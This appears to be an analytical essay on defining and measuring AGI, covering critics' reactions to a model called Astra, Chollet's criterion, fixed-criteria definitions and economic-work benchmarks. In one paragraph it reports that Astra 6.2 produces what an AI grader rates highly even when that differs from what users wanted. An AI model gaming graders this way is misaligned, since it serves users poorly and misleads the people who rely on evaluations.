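Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and says that multiple reports suggest a genuine advance. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI systems need symbolic models of the world, so he felt vindicated by ARC Prize's finding that Astra wrote down the mechanics of games as logical rules. He sees the robustness of this ability as the main unknown. He expects Astra to perform best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended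 tasks in the real world. He describes his assessment as very tentative.

Marcus is often accused of moving the goalposts. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten) that later versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus had replied that the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, remained. He now accepts that Astra builds such models to some unknown extent and asks how robust they are. His demand for robustness dates back to at least 2020, when he put "robust artificial intelligence" in the title of a paper.

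One of Marcus's predictions has held up less well. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that large language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised. Nine months later, he called OpenAI's Astra a genuine advance. He could answer that Astra's symbolic rules make it different from ordinary language models, but he also says outsiders don't know how the system works, so this is hard to check.

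His doubt about open-ended work is easier to test. ARC Prize made a similar distinction in late 2025, writing that AI could reliably automate a kind of task if the model's knowledge covered the subject and the task supplied a signal that could verify an answer. Open-ended work often lacks such a signal. For example, a client who asks for a useful report usually can't supply a program that checks whether the report is useful.

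Early experience with a later model supports Marcus. Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) that Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when that differed from what the user intended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. This evidence is impressions and user reports, and people with complaints may be more likely to write. Still, none of the saturated benchmarks tests well whether a model can work out what someone wants, because nearly all of them specify success in advance.

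Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a more basic criticism in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared current models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He expected a student who did very well after only 100 hours of practice to have a better career. He also suspected that developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models seem less useful than their scores suggest.

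Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count only partly against Sutskever's view. Within a game, Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person, so it learned efficiently from the experience the test provided. But Sutskever's two students differ in how much they practiced before the contest, and OpenAI has not said how many similar games Astra trained on. The results are strong evidence against his view if Astra trained on none, but if it trained on thousands, it may still resemble the first student, who practiced more.

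### Can Chollet's criterion be met?

In December 2024, the month o3 scored high on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet proposed a criterion that does not depend on any one benchmark. ARC Prize quotes him as saying that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize applies this idea to benchmark design. Whenever systems pass one test, it looks for a remaining weakness and builds the next test around it. Chollet stated the criterion before ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out, so new tests were to be expected under it.

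The criterion's reliability depends on how thorough the search for tasks is, and ARC Prize searches mainly among tasks that use grids and simple controls. *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) points out that ARC's tasks also depend on human visual conventions, such as grouping connected cells into objects. The paper argues that general intelligence need not resemble human intelligence and could exceed it in ways that a human-centered test would miss.

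Their alternative uses Sudoku-like puzzles on 6-by-6 grids. Every row and column must contain each of six symbols once, and each puzzle also obeys two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. The researchers trained small networks on 500 combinations of rules. Some networks received a symbolic description of the rules, some received two solved examples, and others received neither. The researchers then tested the networks on increasingly novel puzzles, from new puzzles under familiar rules to puzzles with rules the networks had never seen.

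On puzzles that combined familiar rules in new ways, networks given descriptions of the rules solved 99% and those given examples solved 95%. On new rules whose components had never occurred together in training, networks given descriptions did worse than networks given no information about the rules, while those given examples still did better. These networks have only about a million parameters, so the result may not apply to large models. But researchers can use the method to grade how new a task is without relying on whether people find it easy.

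The phrase "easy for regular humans" also needs a threshold. Only two of 14 players finished bp35, one of the games in ARC-AGI-3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* gives the average human tester's score as 48%, below both of Astra's scores. If a task counts as easy only when most people can do it, some of the games are not easy, and an AI system could fail them and still meet Chollet's criterion.

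No finite number of tests can prove that it is impossible to create tasks that most people can do and the best system cannot. Suppose a system passed 110 tasks drawn at random from everything people find easy. Evaluators could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 2.7% of all the tasks people find easy. That percentage could still include many tasks, and a designer looking for weaknesses would not draw at random. The criterion would be more practical if it measured how much effort a skilled team needed to find a task that most people can do and the best system cannot.

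By that standard, a gap remained in late 2026 if Zvi's account of Astra 6.2 is right, because most people easily understand ordinary requests. Including physical skills would make the gap much wider, since most adults can fold laundry or clear a table in an unfamiliar house. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire, so it seems to include these skills, but the organization's benchmarks do not test them.

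### Would people pass the reverse test?

There are also tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people. For decades, ordinary computers have multiplied 20-digit numbers instantly and beaten nearly everyone at chess. People would not have general intelligence if it required that no such tasks exist.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, accept that conclusion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human intelligence is specialized for the tasks that mattered in evolution, and that people seem general to themselves because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

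Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They propose replacing AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. This has an advantage over a fixed list of tasks because a developer can't prepare for every new skill in advance. Their proposal is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, except that they reject his use of human performance as the benchmark.

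Yet half of Goldfeder and colleagues' definition still uses humans as the reference, since the system must exceed humans at everything humans can do. The other half depends on which tasks are useful, which they leave open, so someone would still have to choose the tasks. Measuring speed also requires deciding what counts as earlier practice, which is the unresolved question about Astra's training.

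Their argument does show that Chollet's criterion measures something narrower than generality, namely whether machines can do what people can do. An employer or a government may want to know exactly that, but a system could fail the criterion because of a few odd weaknesses and still be more capable than people in most respects. If people and machines differ deeply, both the original test and its reverse could remain unsatisfied indefinitely.

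### Criteria fixed in advance

One way to avoid disputes over shifting standards is to write down the requirements before anyone knows which system will meet them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) does this by defining AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus co-authored the paper, so he is committed to a definition that later systems can be checked against.

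The definition is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an influential classification of human mental abilities. It covers ten areas, each worth 10 points:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories. These scores are from 2025 and do not cover Astra. Because the scoring limits how much any one area can count toward AGI, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, Astra's much better results on FrontierMath could not raise the total.

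A total score can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth would score 90%, even if that zero meant it could never remember anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore emphasize the profile of scores across areas as well as the total. They treat a very long context window, which lets a model consider more text at once, as a workaround for missing long-term memory. ARC Prize and OpenAI faced a similar problem when they disagreed about whether retained reasoning and automatic summaries should count as part of a model.

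The forecasting site Metaculus set an earlier and lower bar. Its question about "weakly general AI", opened in 2020, requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90% on a difficult version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun task that also appeared in SuperGLUE
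- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The question was still open in July 2026, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems lacked the abilities it was meant to test. The SAT mathematics, for example, is far easier than FrontierMath, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which could disqualify it however well it did. The Loebner Prize has also stopped running, which leaves more room for argument about what would count as passing. Fixed criteria prevent critics from adding requirements after a success, but they can become outdated when developers build systems in a way nobody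 expected.

Marcus made another advance commitment at the end of 2024, when he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them. Two of the ten resemble work that AI systems have since done. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. The other is to convert arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify. Astra's results on small grid games and a few famous conjectures make success on these two tasks look more likely, but they don't cover "almost any" game or "arbitrary" proofs. Other tasks on the list, such as writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, would require human judges, whose verdicts would be easy to dispute.

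### Tests of economic work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". EconoTimes points out that this standard differs from ARC Prize's because it concerns performance at work rather than the efficiency of learning. A system could meet OpenAI's standard after enormous amounts of practice on every job. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody can assess whether a system meets such a definition, because the set of tasks to test keeps growing.

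A sample of jobs is still better than no evidence. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, but OpenAI's announcement of Astra did not include a GDPval score. On GDPval-AA v2, a version run by Artificial Analysis, Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Live Science. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning about long documents. Astra had made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, so better performance on unfamiliar games did not improve its results in every kind of office work.

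These results also count against Brockman's claim by his own earlier standard. Before Astra, when he considered OpenAI 70% to 80% of the way to AGI, he told an interviewer that he expected AGI to still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, R&D World reports. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business workflows across several applications, and 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0. If those tasks are representative, Astra does not meet Brockman's earlier description. Scores for skilled office workers on the same tasks would make the comparison much clearer, since faulty or ambiguous tasks could keep people below 100% too.

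The best score is lower still, at 12%, on GDPx, a test of economic work that SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip and AI industries and does not develop the models that compete on the test, so it has less reason than OpenAI to favor one of them, though it does have a commercial interest in attention to AI. The low score is evidence against the claim that current systems can do most economically valuable work, provided that experienced workers would do much better under the same conditions. It gives little indication of how long the gap will last, since the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for only a few months.
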